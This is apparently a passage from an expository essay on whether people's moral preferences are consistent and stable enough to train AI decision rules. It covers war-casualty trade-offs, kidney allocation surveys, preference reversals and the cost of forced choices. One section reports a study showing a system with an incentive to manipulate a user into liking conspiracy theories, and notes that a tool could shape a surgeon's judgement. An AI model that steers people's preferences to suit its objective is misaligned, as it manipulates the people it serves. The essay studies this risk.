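Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested for consistency in a different way, in a much larger experiment reported in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country could bomb enemy civilians, which would bring a quicker surrender and save soldiers on both sides, or it could spare the civilians and keep fighting conventionally, or do some of each. Participants chose what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. They then answered all 21 again with a change to the story, such as the soldiers having volunteered instead of being drafted.

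In one scenario, 7 million soldiers are at risk, and sacrificing civilians can save them. Participants could sacrifice no civilians and save no soldiers, sacrifice 1 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers, or sacrifice 2 million to save all 7 million.

Guzmán and colleagues used the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to check the answers for cycles across several scenarios. Their supplement gives an example, with all figures in millions.

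| Scenario | Chosen: civilians spared, soldiers saved | Also available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 7 |
| 3 | 0 and 7 | 2 and 3 |

Each choice is reasonable by itself. But if saving more lives is always better, "1 and 4" beats "1 and 3", and "2 and 3" beats "2 and 2". The choices then rank "2 and 2" first and "2 and 3" last, even though "2 and 3" is better than "2 and 2".

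Such cycles are hard to avoid by luck. Simulated participants who chose at random made a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. In the basic version of the story, 71% of real participants made none. Some of them spared every civilian all 21 times, which can't produce a contradiction. However, 64% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and 59% of them also made no violations. Only 39% of simulated participants who were consistent except for one random slip made none.

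### Why a linear score picks an extreme

A linear score could not have produced most of these compromises. In the scenario above, 3.5 million more soldiers die for each million civilians spared. Someone who values a civilian's life at more than 3.5 soldiers' lives should therefore spare as many civilians as possible, and someone who values it at less should spare none. Because the trade-off is a straight line, a compromise never scores higher than both extremes. In the basic version, only 6% of participants switched from one extreme to the other as the scenarios changed, and another 31% chose the same extreme every time. A linear score allows both patterns.

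Guzmán and colleagues rounded the options to whole millions, so they were not quite on a straight line. No middle option was above the line joining the two extremes, where it could have been the best choice even under a linear score. In 11 of the 15 scenarios that offered a compromise, every middle option was strictly below the line, so a linear score would never select one. In our example, a coin toss between the two extremes would spare 1 million civilians and save 3.5 million soldiers on average, half a million more soldiers than the compromise. In the other four scenarios, some middle options were exactly on the line, where they tie with the extremes at one particular exchange rate. No single rate gives a tie in more than two scenarios, so a person who applied linear utility without error could have compromised at most twice. Of the people who compromised, 85% did so at least three times.

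A simulation by Guzmán and colleagues partly tests whether linear utility with noise could explain the compromises. It took participants who always chose consistent extremes and added random compromises. Among people with six or seven compromises, for whom staying consistent is hardest, 27% of the simulated participants made seven or fewer violations, compared with about 90% of the real ones. The simulation spread its errors over all scenarios, whereas a noisy linear chooser would make most of them near a tie, where they affect consistency less. Simulating that pattern of errors might come closer to the data, but the gap is large.

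A utility function with curves handles the compromises easily. Guzmán and colleagues fitted one to the average answer in each scenario, and for the basic version it comes out very nearly as

$$v = \sqrt{0.61\,c} + \sqrt{0.39\,s}$$

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. Sparing all the civilians in our example scores 1.10, saving all the soldiers scores 1.65 and the compromise scores 1.86. This is an additive utility in which each further life of either kind counts for less. The precise curve deserves some caution, because an average of extreme answers would also land in the middle. The evidence against straight lines comes from the individuals who compromised.

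The weights also depended on the story. The civilian weight of 0.61 rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Most participants changed their judgements between versions but were largely consistent within each. They would seem to have two conflicting rankings in a survey that recorded only the numbers of dead, but if it also recorded willingness, their answers could fit a single ranking with an interaction, in which willingness changes the weight given to each death.

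Pairwise comparisons can detect the curve only if a researcher picks the right pairs. Any choice between the two extremes fits some exchange rate. But under a linear score, someone who prefers the compromise to saving all the soldiers must value a civilian at more than four soldiers, and someone who prefers it to sparing all the civilians must value a civilian at less than three. No exchange rate fits both preferences, so a person who gives both answers can't be using a linear score, provided that neither answer is a mistake.

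### Does the ranking survive a change of question?

The war experiment used the same form of question throughout. If a ranking reflects a person's preferences rather than the survey's design, it should also stay the same when researchers ask the question differently.

The smallest such change is to swap the order of the options. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 Americans how an AI system should act when values such as safety, honesty and autonomy conflict. In one scenario, a user with little in savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The assistant can write it as asked or discuss the consequences first. Participants saw each of ten scenarios twice, with the options reversed, and made the same choice 79% of the time. We can't attribute the other 21% to order alone, because some people would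 have changed their answers even if they had seen the same order twice. Someone who chose one option with probability 0.88, regardless of order, would also give matching answers 79% of the time. People took nine seconds longer on the scenarios where their answers differed. Mitic and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indifference rather than careless clicking, but a hard conflict would also slow people down.

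A larger change is to show the options one at a time, which psychologists call separate evaluation, instead of together, which they call joint evaluation. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants in all. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the actions separately, but better when they saw both together. The same reversal appeared when the same people did both tasks. No fixed score for the two actions, linear or not, can fit both judgments. A linear score would need a penalty for direct killing that outweighs the extra lives saved in separate evaluation but not in joint evaluation.

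In *Rational Choice in Context* (2022), Sher, McKenzie and their co-authors point out that a reversal like this shows inconsistency only if people have the same information in both settings and a complete ranking of the options. The information may well differ here, and people can change their judgement after learning something relevant without contradicting themselves. *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* explains that some characteristics are hard to assess in isolation, so people give them less weight until they have something to compare them with. The number of people saved is plausibly one of them, because it is hard to say how good it is to save "many" until we see a case where the same death saves only a few.

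There is some evidence that joint evaluation, which pairwise surveys rely on, shows what people really think. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and gave different ratings to 62% of the pairs. The differences were mostly modest, averaging about one point on a six-point scale across all pairs. When participants could reconsider, those who saw the two cases on one screen fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for those who saw them on separate screens again. People apparently regard at least some of their separate judgements as mistakes, and a side-by-side comparison helps them notice. But about a quarter of the inconsistencies stayed exactly the same even on one screen, and *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* calls it "far too simple" to conclude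 that joint evaluation is more reliable because it offers more information. Putting two patients side by side can also draw attention to a small difference that neither the respondent nor the patients would otherwise have cared about.

New information is a less convincing explanation for inconsistent answers when people consider both options in both tasks. In a matching task, the researcher leaves out one number and asks what value would make the options equally good. Suppose a respondent says that six extra years of life would exactly offset one dependent, but then gives a kidney to a patient with a dependent over one who would gain eight more years. A dependent is worth six years in the matching answer but more than eight in the choice. Landy and colleagues found that people judged killing directly to save many as the better action more often in matching than when they chose between the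 actions or rated them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, had 500 people compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. Effectiveness counted for more in matching than in choice or rating. A linear model might fit the answers from each method well, but the exchange rates would differ, and a hospital would have to decide which to use.

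Adding a third option can also change the choice between two others. Suppose one rescue plan has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and another has a 30% chance of saving 33. A third plan with a 40% chance of saving 22 is worse than the first, so adding it should make no difference. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested dilemmas with this structure and found that such a decoy made people more likely to choose the plan that beat it. When they moved the decoy so that the other plan beat it, some of the same people switched to that plan. This violates Luce's choice axiom and is inconsistent with any model that gives each plan a fixed score. It can't be detected in a survey that only offers pairs. Hao and Lewis found the effect in several kinds of dilemma, including some without numbers, though its size varied, partly because people disagreed about which level of a feature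 was better.

Some effects of this type also occur in pairwise surveys, because how similar two options look can determine which feature a person attends to. *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants chose between saving more people from a smaller harm and fewer people from a greater one. Two-fifths used a similarity heuristic. If the harms looked alike and the numbers did not, they ignored the harms and chose to save more people. This heuristic can produce a cycle, as in the following hypothetical case.

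| Group | People saved | Years of life each would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 20 |

A respondent who sees losses of 30 and 25 years as similar saves B over A, because B is twice as large. They save C over B for the same reason. But the difference between 30 and 20 years is too large to ignore, so if they give priority to the people who would lose most, they save A over C. Someone who wanted to save the most years of life would choose C over B, B over A, and C over A. Someone who always gave priority to the greatest individual loss would make the opposite choice in all three pairs.

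*Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements* reports that the heuristic led to choices that no standard theory of justice allows, and argues that we should not trust people's judgements in such cases. A designer who accepts this has no reason to want a system that copies those judgements, so a linear model's failure to predict these choices might count in its favour. But the designer would still be overruling two-fifths of respondents, and it would be better to first show them their three choices together and ask which one they want to change.

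## Do people give the same moral answer when asked again?

People who see the same pair of kidney patients again a few days later usually choose the same patient. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three survey sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

The 60-question sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people were less likely to recognise the pairs. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The features conflicted more in the other four pairs, and people's answers to those were significantly less stable. In one of the four, patient A had no past crimes or drinking habit but was obese and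 had no dependents, while patient B had a normal weight and three dependents but also two past violent crimes and one drink a day.

### Two measures of stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses A eight times is 80% stable. The measure can't fall below 50%, and chance usually pushes it higher. If a person flips a coin for all ten answers, the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average, for a score of about 62%. With six answers, the number from three sessions, the average is 66%. Someone who leans towards A, with a 60% chance of choosing it each time, averages about 65% over ten answers, so a low score may reflect either a weak preference or none.

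Keswani and colleagues measured model stability using all 60 answers in each session. They fitted a separate logistic model to each session and used the models to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs. They then calculated the agreement between two sessions' predictions, corrected for chance.

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

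Suppose two models agree on 85% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand patient half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, which we would expect if people's priorities were drifting. But the rank correlation was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the variation. Two models of the same person can also differ even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine eight weights precisely.

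### How much disagreement comes from the method?

An earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In Study Two, average response stability was close to or above 99% on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% on three hard ones. On the hard pair that divided participants 53 to 47, average stability was 86%, so most of the split came from disagreement between people rather than random answers.

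Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to separate sessions and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows the results for logistic models in Study Two.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person on different days | 82.7% |
| Different people | 77.7% |
| A perfectly consistent rule on different days | 89.3% |

The consistent rule favours the patient who has waited longer, then breaks ties by dependents, years of life gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. It always makes the same choice for the same pair, but models fitted to different sets of 60 of its choices still differed on about 11% of pairs. The method could therefore account for well over half of the 17% disagreement between models of the same person.

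Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap between 82.7% and 89.3% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. This evidence is fairly weak because the rule they used for comparison never makes a mistake. Someone with fixed priorities who sometimes makes mistakes would also produce models that agree less than 89.3% of the time. A better baseline would add a realistic rate of random errors to the rule.

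It is also surprising that models of the same person agreed only five points more than models of different people did. This gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other. Boerstler and colleagues fitted each model to all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but to a single session when comparing a person with themselves. Models fitted to less data are more erratic, which would lower the agreement between models of the same person.

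### The accuracy ceiling

If a person gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, a model whose only input is the two patients can predict at most 86% of their answers to it on average. The model has to make the same prediction every time, and the best one is the usual answer. Adding curves or interactions, or using a neural network, can't raise this limit.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurately any model can predict people's choices. In Study Two, average stability was 93% across the six repeated pairs, half of them easy and half hard. If the random pairs had a similar mix, no model could predict much more than 93% of those answers. The linear models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to data from the same study already predicted 89%, so better formulas, extra features and larger samples would together add at most about four points. The mix is a guess, but these figures suggest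 that inconsistency may limit accuracy more than the assumption of linear utility does.

The ceiling also helps explain why some people are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure of stability. A neural network that scores each patient had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the neural network did.

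Knowing how stable a person's answers are doesn't help much in predicting them. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of stability to models of people's pooled choices about which patient should get a kidney. Across three types of model and two datasets, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.2. We should expect roughly this, because if we know that someone wavers, we can trust predictions about them less, but we still don't know which patient they will choose.

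Some researchers judge a model by comparing its accuracy with how often people repeat their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for simulating individual survey respondents, people reproduced their own answers with an average accuracy of 81.7%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the simulated respondents reached 71.7%, or about 88% of this benchmark. The comparison is useful, but a model can exceed the benchmark. If a person gives their usual answer to a two-option question 86% of the time, two of their answers will match only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 86% of the time, or 113% of that person's benchmark.

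A model can also be more consistent than the person it represents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered questions from a general social survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer to 80% of them. When simulations of these people were asked again, the simulations gave the same answer to about 95% of questions. Someone who consulted such a simulation could wrongly conclude from its consistency that the person has a settled view.

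The ceiling applies only to models that aren't given the time of each answer. If someone chose A throughout the first week and B throughout the second, their response stability would be 50%, but a model given the date could predict every answer. Whether the ceiling can be raised therefore depends on why answers change.

### Close calls

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will change some answers even if their priorities stay the same. It predicts that a person will give their usual answer 86% of the time when the two patients' scores differ by 1.8, and 99% of the time when they differ by 4.6. A person with a fixed linear utility could therefore be as stable on the easy pairs, and as unstable on the hard ones, as the participants in Study Two.

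As this explanation predicts, Boerstler and colleagues found that people answered the hard pairs more consistently when their fitted scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The amount of information seems to matter less than the conflict in it. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, as they did in the hard pairs, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

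Haste doesn't explain the inconsistent answers well either. Stability was 93.1% among all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% among those that took at least nine seconds. On the pair that divided people 53 to 47, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1 seconds. People apparently hesitated over these answers rather than clicking carelessly.

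Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers were less stable on difficult pairs, but this result follows partly from how they measured difficulty. They called a pair difficult if a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close. Someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which bring all the scores closer together, so every pair looks difficult for that person. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each person's weights to the same overall length.

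Close calls are unstable outside medicine too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their original preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 comparisons, not much better than chance. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences. This reduces noise but removes the close calls, which reveal the most about a person's exchange rates.

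### Simplification with practice

Some people seem to simplify their decisions as they answer more questions. Of the 404 participants, 147 had stable answers and stable models, and another 49 had stable answers although their models changed. In both groups, choices came to depend on fewer features over the sessions, and the most important feature gained influence.

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may get tired and fall back on the one or two features that matter most to them, in which case a system should probably ignore the change. Or they may start with a complicated approach and learn from practice what they care about, in which case the later answers are better evidence. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were usually days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off in between, though boredom with the study might not have.

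These people may also have just made fewer mistakes with practice, without simplifying anything. The fitted models would then assign less spurious weight to features that had never mattered to them, so their choices would appear to depend on fewer features even though their priorities were the same.

### A real change of view

The 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models are the most likely to have changed their views, since the importance of different features to their choices shifted a lot between sessions. But they also answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models, so they may have been deciding each case on impulse.

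If people's views change, a model trained on their earlier answers should become less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues tested this by training a neural network on each person's first session and using it to predict their answers in later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the estimated error rate started at 24% and rose by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of questions since training. For people who were stable on both, it started at 14% and rose by about 1.4 points. Most of the difference between the groups was present from the start, so inconsistency caused far more errors than gradual changes of view over the week or so of the study, though this could be quite different over several years.

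Philosophers usually welcome a change of view if the person has a reason for it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for such reasons. They asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Answers on the hard kidney pairs were less stable, because 14% instability there means 86% response stability, and someone with that stability would give two different answers 24% of the time.

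In a third round, 241 of these people answered again and said whether they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds. Only 16% said that doing so had changed their mind, and they made about a fifth of the switches from one side to the other. This suggests that most of the switches had some other cause. Reasoned change could account for less than a fifth, since some of these people's switches may also have been noise, or for more, since people don't always know why their judgement changed.

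### How to tell the explanations apart

Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers, though that order is often the best clue to why they changed. Suppose two people see the same pair twice in each of five sessions.

- The first answers AA, AA, AA, BB, BB.
- The second answers AB, AA, BA, AB, AB.

Both people's answers are 60% stable. The first person is consistent within every session and switches once between sessions, as we would expect from a change of view. The second gives conflicting answers within four of the five sessions, and so seems to have found the two options nearly equal. A third pattern, such as AA, BB, AA, BB, AA, would suggest that the person's priorities vary from day to day. Both large kidney surveys repeated pairs within and between sessions, so their data could show which pattern is most common.

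Another test needs only three sessions. If someone chooses A with a fixed probability p, the answers "A then B" and "B then A" are equally likely, since each has probability p(1 − p). In either case, the third answer is A with probability p. So among people whose first two answers differ, half should return to their first answer in the third session, whatever their values of p. If all the changes were lasting, nobody would return to their first answer. If 30% of these people did, a reasonable estimate would be that 60% of the changes were noise and 40% were lasting.

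In a related test, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who had switched sides between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of switching between the second and third as people who had not. We would expect this if many people were wavering, and it is evidence against most changes being lasting. A minority could still have changed their minds for good, and the share of people who returned to their first answer would give a better estimate of how many did.

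These tests don't identify simplification, because doing so requires more information about when and how people answered. The table shows what each explanation predicts and what data would help test it.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Answers vary as much within a session as between sessions, mostly when scores are similar | The same pairs repeated minutes apart and days apart |
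| Simplification through tiredness | People use fewer features late in a session and more again after a break | Answers from the start and end of each session |
| Simplification through learning | People use fewer features, and this lasts after a break | Several sessions, plus the person's own view of the simpler rule |
| Change of view | Answers agree within a session, then switch and stay switched | Three or more sessions, with reasons for each switch |

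Even with this data, some answers may not reflect a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings people gave to chatbot responses. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer someone gives only because they were asked. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A probabilistic model could fit both kinds of answer, but only a constructed preference is evidence of the person's values.

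Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers still need to know why a person's answers vary, even with richer noise models. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, it makes sense to treat this as a weak preference for A. It makes much less sense if the 75% comes from the wording of the question. Researchers can check which explanation applies by repeating a question in different words as well as on different days.

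### Which answer should a system follow?

If a person favours patient A in the first session and patient B in the last, a system could follow the first answer, the last answer, an average of all the person's answers, or the one the person thought about most.

Averaging repeated answers works well if the changes are noise. For someone with 86% stability, the majority of three answers matches their usual answer 95% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 98% of the time. If someone gives their usual answer only 60% of the time, the majority of five matches it just 68% of the time. That person has little reason to mind which patient the system picks, but the patients have good reason to, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. They think 80% to 90% stability may be enough for some purposes, but that a kidney should not go to one patient over another because of a temporary mood.

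Averaging works badly if the person's view has changed, because the averaged exchange rate may be one they have never held.

The case for following a participant's first answer is that neither the survey nor the system has had much chance to influence it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Answering sixty comparisons could lead a participant to care about a feature they would otherwise have ignored. However, participants have had the least practice when they give their first answer, and following it permanently would prevent them from correcting their mistakes.

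Using a person's last answer respects their current view, and it is the obvious choice if practice helps people work out what they think, but a poor one if they were just tired. Self-reports in the kidney study give some reason for caution. People with the most stable answers relied on few features, but at the end they rated more features as important than their choices suggested. If those ratings are right, their later choices left out considerations they would want a system to include.

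A more serious problem arises if the system can influence the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed him enough. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and showing him each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at the time has a positive total from the third step, so it has an incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, following his first answer would mean showing them to him forever.

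A tool that advises the same surgeon every week has more opportunity for this kind of influence than a survey on kidney allocation does. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's kidney choices varied with the feedback they received and its source. If the tool kept learning from the surgeon's latest decisions, and the surgeon tended to defer to the tool, they could come to agree without the tool getting any better at representing the surgeon's own judgement.

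Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, including the first, the current and the final ones. Each either encourages an AI system to influence people in ways they might object to or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing. They conclude that there may be no general definition of the best behaviour when preferences change, but they think acceptable compromises are still possible, as they are when people help each other.

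Following the most considered answer avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't assume that earlier or later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues suggest following changes that come from reflection or new values and ignoring those that come from fatigue or lapses of attention. Kanwal and Tran also want a system to support changes that people endorse on reflection. But choices alone rarely show which changes these are, so someone has to ask, and being asked can change the answer. For example, a person who sees that two of their answers conflict may pick one just to look consistent.

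Excluding people who give inconsistent answers can bias the results. In one set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Either way, excluding these raters would change whose standards a system trained on the ratings learned.

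For a policy such as kidney allocation, the best answer to use is the one a person has considered most carefully. Researchers have time to ask people again before the policy takes effect, and careless answers can harm patients. Researchers could show each participant the pairs they answered inconsistently, ask which answer they stand by and why, and keep the original answers to check whether the review pushed people in one direction. If someone still can't settle on an answer, the researchers should record that rather than use their last answer.

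## What if people cannot choose, or care about the overall pattern of decisions?

A survey that asks which of two patients should get a kidney assumes that the respondent can choose, and that the right choice doesn't depend on who gets the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si built a mathematical model of a person for whom either assumption can fail, and used it to work out what errors forced choices would then produce. Their results come mainly from proofs and simulations, so they show which errors are possible but not how common they are.

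### Priorities about whole rules

A decision rule is a complete policy, with a choice for every case that could come up. In the model, a person holds several priorities, and each one ranks all possible rules from best to worst. One priority might favour rules that save the most people, and another might favour rules that spread harm evenly across groups. Priority j gives rule F a utility $u_j(F)$ and has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The total value of a rule is

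$$U(F) = \sum_j \omega_j u_j(F)$$

Flanigan and Si use this total to measure how much a badly learned rule loses. They don't assume that the person prefers the rule with the highest total, because some conflicts between priorities may have no resolution.

A pairwise question is about a single case, so respondents who care about the overall pattern of decisions have to translate their priorities into a judgment about that case. For each priority, they consider how much better the rule would be if it chose A instead of B in this case and kept its other decisions the same. If the answer is the same whatever those other decisions are, the priority is perfectly separable. If it varies, the respondent has to combine the possible answers, for example by averaging them. The model then adds up the weighted evidence for A and for B separately, so that strong reasons on both sides don't cancel out.

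The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where every priority is perfectly separable and any lead in the evidence, however small, favours one side. In this case, only the difference between the two totals matters, and conflict appears only as noisy answers. Flanigan and Si prove that the same is true of other models that compare one score per option, including Thurstone's. A linear utility function is an even narrower case, with one priority for each feature.

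### When one decision depends on another

Suppose a system will allocate two kidneys, each to either a rural or an urban patient, and the patients are otherwise alike. A respondent has a target share of the kidneys for each group. Following Flanigan and Si, we can score a rule by squaring the gap between each group's actual share and its target, adding the two squares, and negating the sum. If the target is half each, one kidney per group scores 0, and giving both to the same group scores −0.5.

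The survey asks who should get the first kidney. The table shows what the respondent has to consider if the target for rural patients is 50%, and if it is 60%.

| Rural target | Second kidney goes to | Score if first goes to rural patient | Score if first goes to urban patient | Gain from choosing rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Urban patient | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 50% | Rural patient | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
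| 60% | Urban patient | −0.02 | −0.72 | +0.70 |
| 60% | Rural patient | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.30 |

With a target of 50%, the two possibilities cancel out. A respondent who gives them equal weight has no reason to pick either patient, and the same goes for the question about the second kidney. Their answers will look like those of someone who doesn't care about the groups. But this respondent would object strongly to a system that gave both kidneys to urban patients, which the indifferent person wouldn't mind.

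Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when it always cancels like this. They prove that pairwise questions about single cases cannot identify its weight, which could be anything from 0 to just under 1. Removing the priority scales all the remaining gaps in evidence by the same factor, which is indistinguishable from a change in how noisy the person's answers are. Neither more answers nor a learner designed to allow for the priority would help.

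A minor priority can then determine the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a rule divides two goods between a member of the respondent's family and a stranger. Suppose the respondent puts a weight of 0.9 on ensuring that neither person goes without, and 0.1 on helping family. The larger priority cancels out in both questions, so the answers favour the family member each time, and a standard learner would give that person both goods. By the respondent's priorities, giving both goods to the family member has a total value of 0.10, compared with 0.95 for giving one to each person.

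With a target of 60%, the priority affects the answers, but in a misleading way. The average gain from choosing the rural patient is +0.20, so the respondent favours that patient in both questions. A standard learner would infer a preference for rural patients and give them both kidneys, which scores −0.32, whereas an even split scores −0.02. The information isn't necessarily lost in this case, because a learner that modelled the respondent as aiming for a share might interpret the same answers correctly. Priorities of this kind can also produce circular choices.

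The details of the case, as well as the type of priority, therefore determine whether a priority vanishes or is only distorted. Flanigan and Si construct small examples in which three common priorities vanish: giving groups equal shares, protecting whoever is worst off, and treating patients alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic. The problem can also arise with more than two kidneys because, with a target of half each, every set of other decisions that favours the rural patient has a mirror image that favours the urban one.

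The cancellation depends on the respondent treating those mirror images as equally important, and real people may not. Someone who believes rural patients usually lose out might choose the rural patient for that reason. The priority would show up in the answers, but the fitted model would represent it as a fixed bonus for rural patients and keep applying it after the gap had closed.

A single question about the pattern would do better. If we ask whether both kidneys should go to urban patients or one to each group, a respondent with a target of 50% can answer easily. The heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues used questions of this type, about the yearly results of whole policies. But with its linear utilities, a higher transplant rate for disadvantaged patients is always better, so they couldn't represent someone who wants a group to get a particular share and no more.

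### Indifference and conflict

Someone who can judge each case by itself may still be unable to choose. In the model, this depends on the total evidence for both sides and on how much the evidence for one side exceeds the evidence for the other. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent because little is at stake. If the total is high enough but the difference is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

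Suppose dependents and years of life gained each have a weight of 0.5, both features run from 0 to 1, and both thresholds are 0.25. The person then needs about 1.7 times as much evidence on one side as on the other to make a choice.

| A's lead on dependents | B's lead on years | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifference |
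| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Chooses A |

The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 50% chance in both of the first two rows. A respondent forced to choose might also split their answers evenly in both cases, so repeating the question wouldn't show which state they were in. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that forcing a choice between options a person can't compare can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

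Experimenters have found ways to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes studies that let people say they can't compare two options. It also describes a proposal to infer this when someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision, which an indifferent person has no reason to do. The distinction matters when a system acts on the answers. The system can pick either patient if the respondent is indifferent, but a respondent who can't compare them may want someone to review the case.

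There is some evidence that people feel conflicted when answering questions about kidney allocation. Flanigan and Si searched the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen interviews contained at least one sign, and eight contained signs in at least two of the three comparisons. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count of 18 probably overstates the problem, since the researchers had picked difficult pairs and people often say "I think maybe" about things they are fairly sure of.

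### What forced answers cost

To measure the harm, Flanigan and Si simulated people who can judge each case on its own but are sometimes indecisive. Each case had five candidates described by five features, and the simulation covered 40 sets of weights. The learner chose questions using BALD and assumed the Bradley-Terry model. When simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they chose in one of three ways.

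The table shows how much value the learned rule lost. It gives the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates in a case, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

| How the person settles it | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that favours either side | 1.1% | 17% |
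| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The weights were further off, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. In 38 of the 40 runs, people who fell back on their most important priority seemed to care about it more than they really did. Those who favoured candidates like themselves pulled the weights towards their own features in 35 runs. Coin flips also caused errors, but not in either of these directions.

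The small average losses are reassuring only if real cases resemble the simulated ones, whose features were independent and evenly spread. A hospital that kept facing the same hard trade-off could do much worse than average. The second row may not always describe a mistake, because someone with a protected value might sincerely want that value to settle every hard case. The extra weight would then be closer to their view. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that treating such a rule as mere survey behaviour is not neutral.

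### Letting people report indecision

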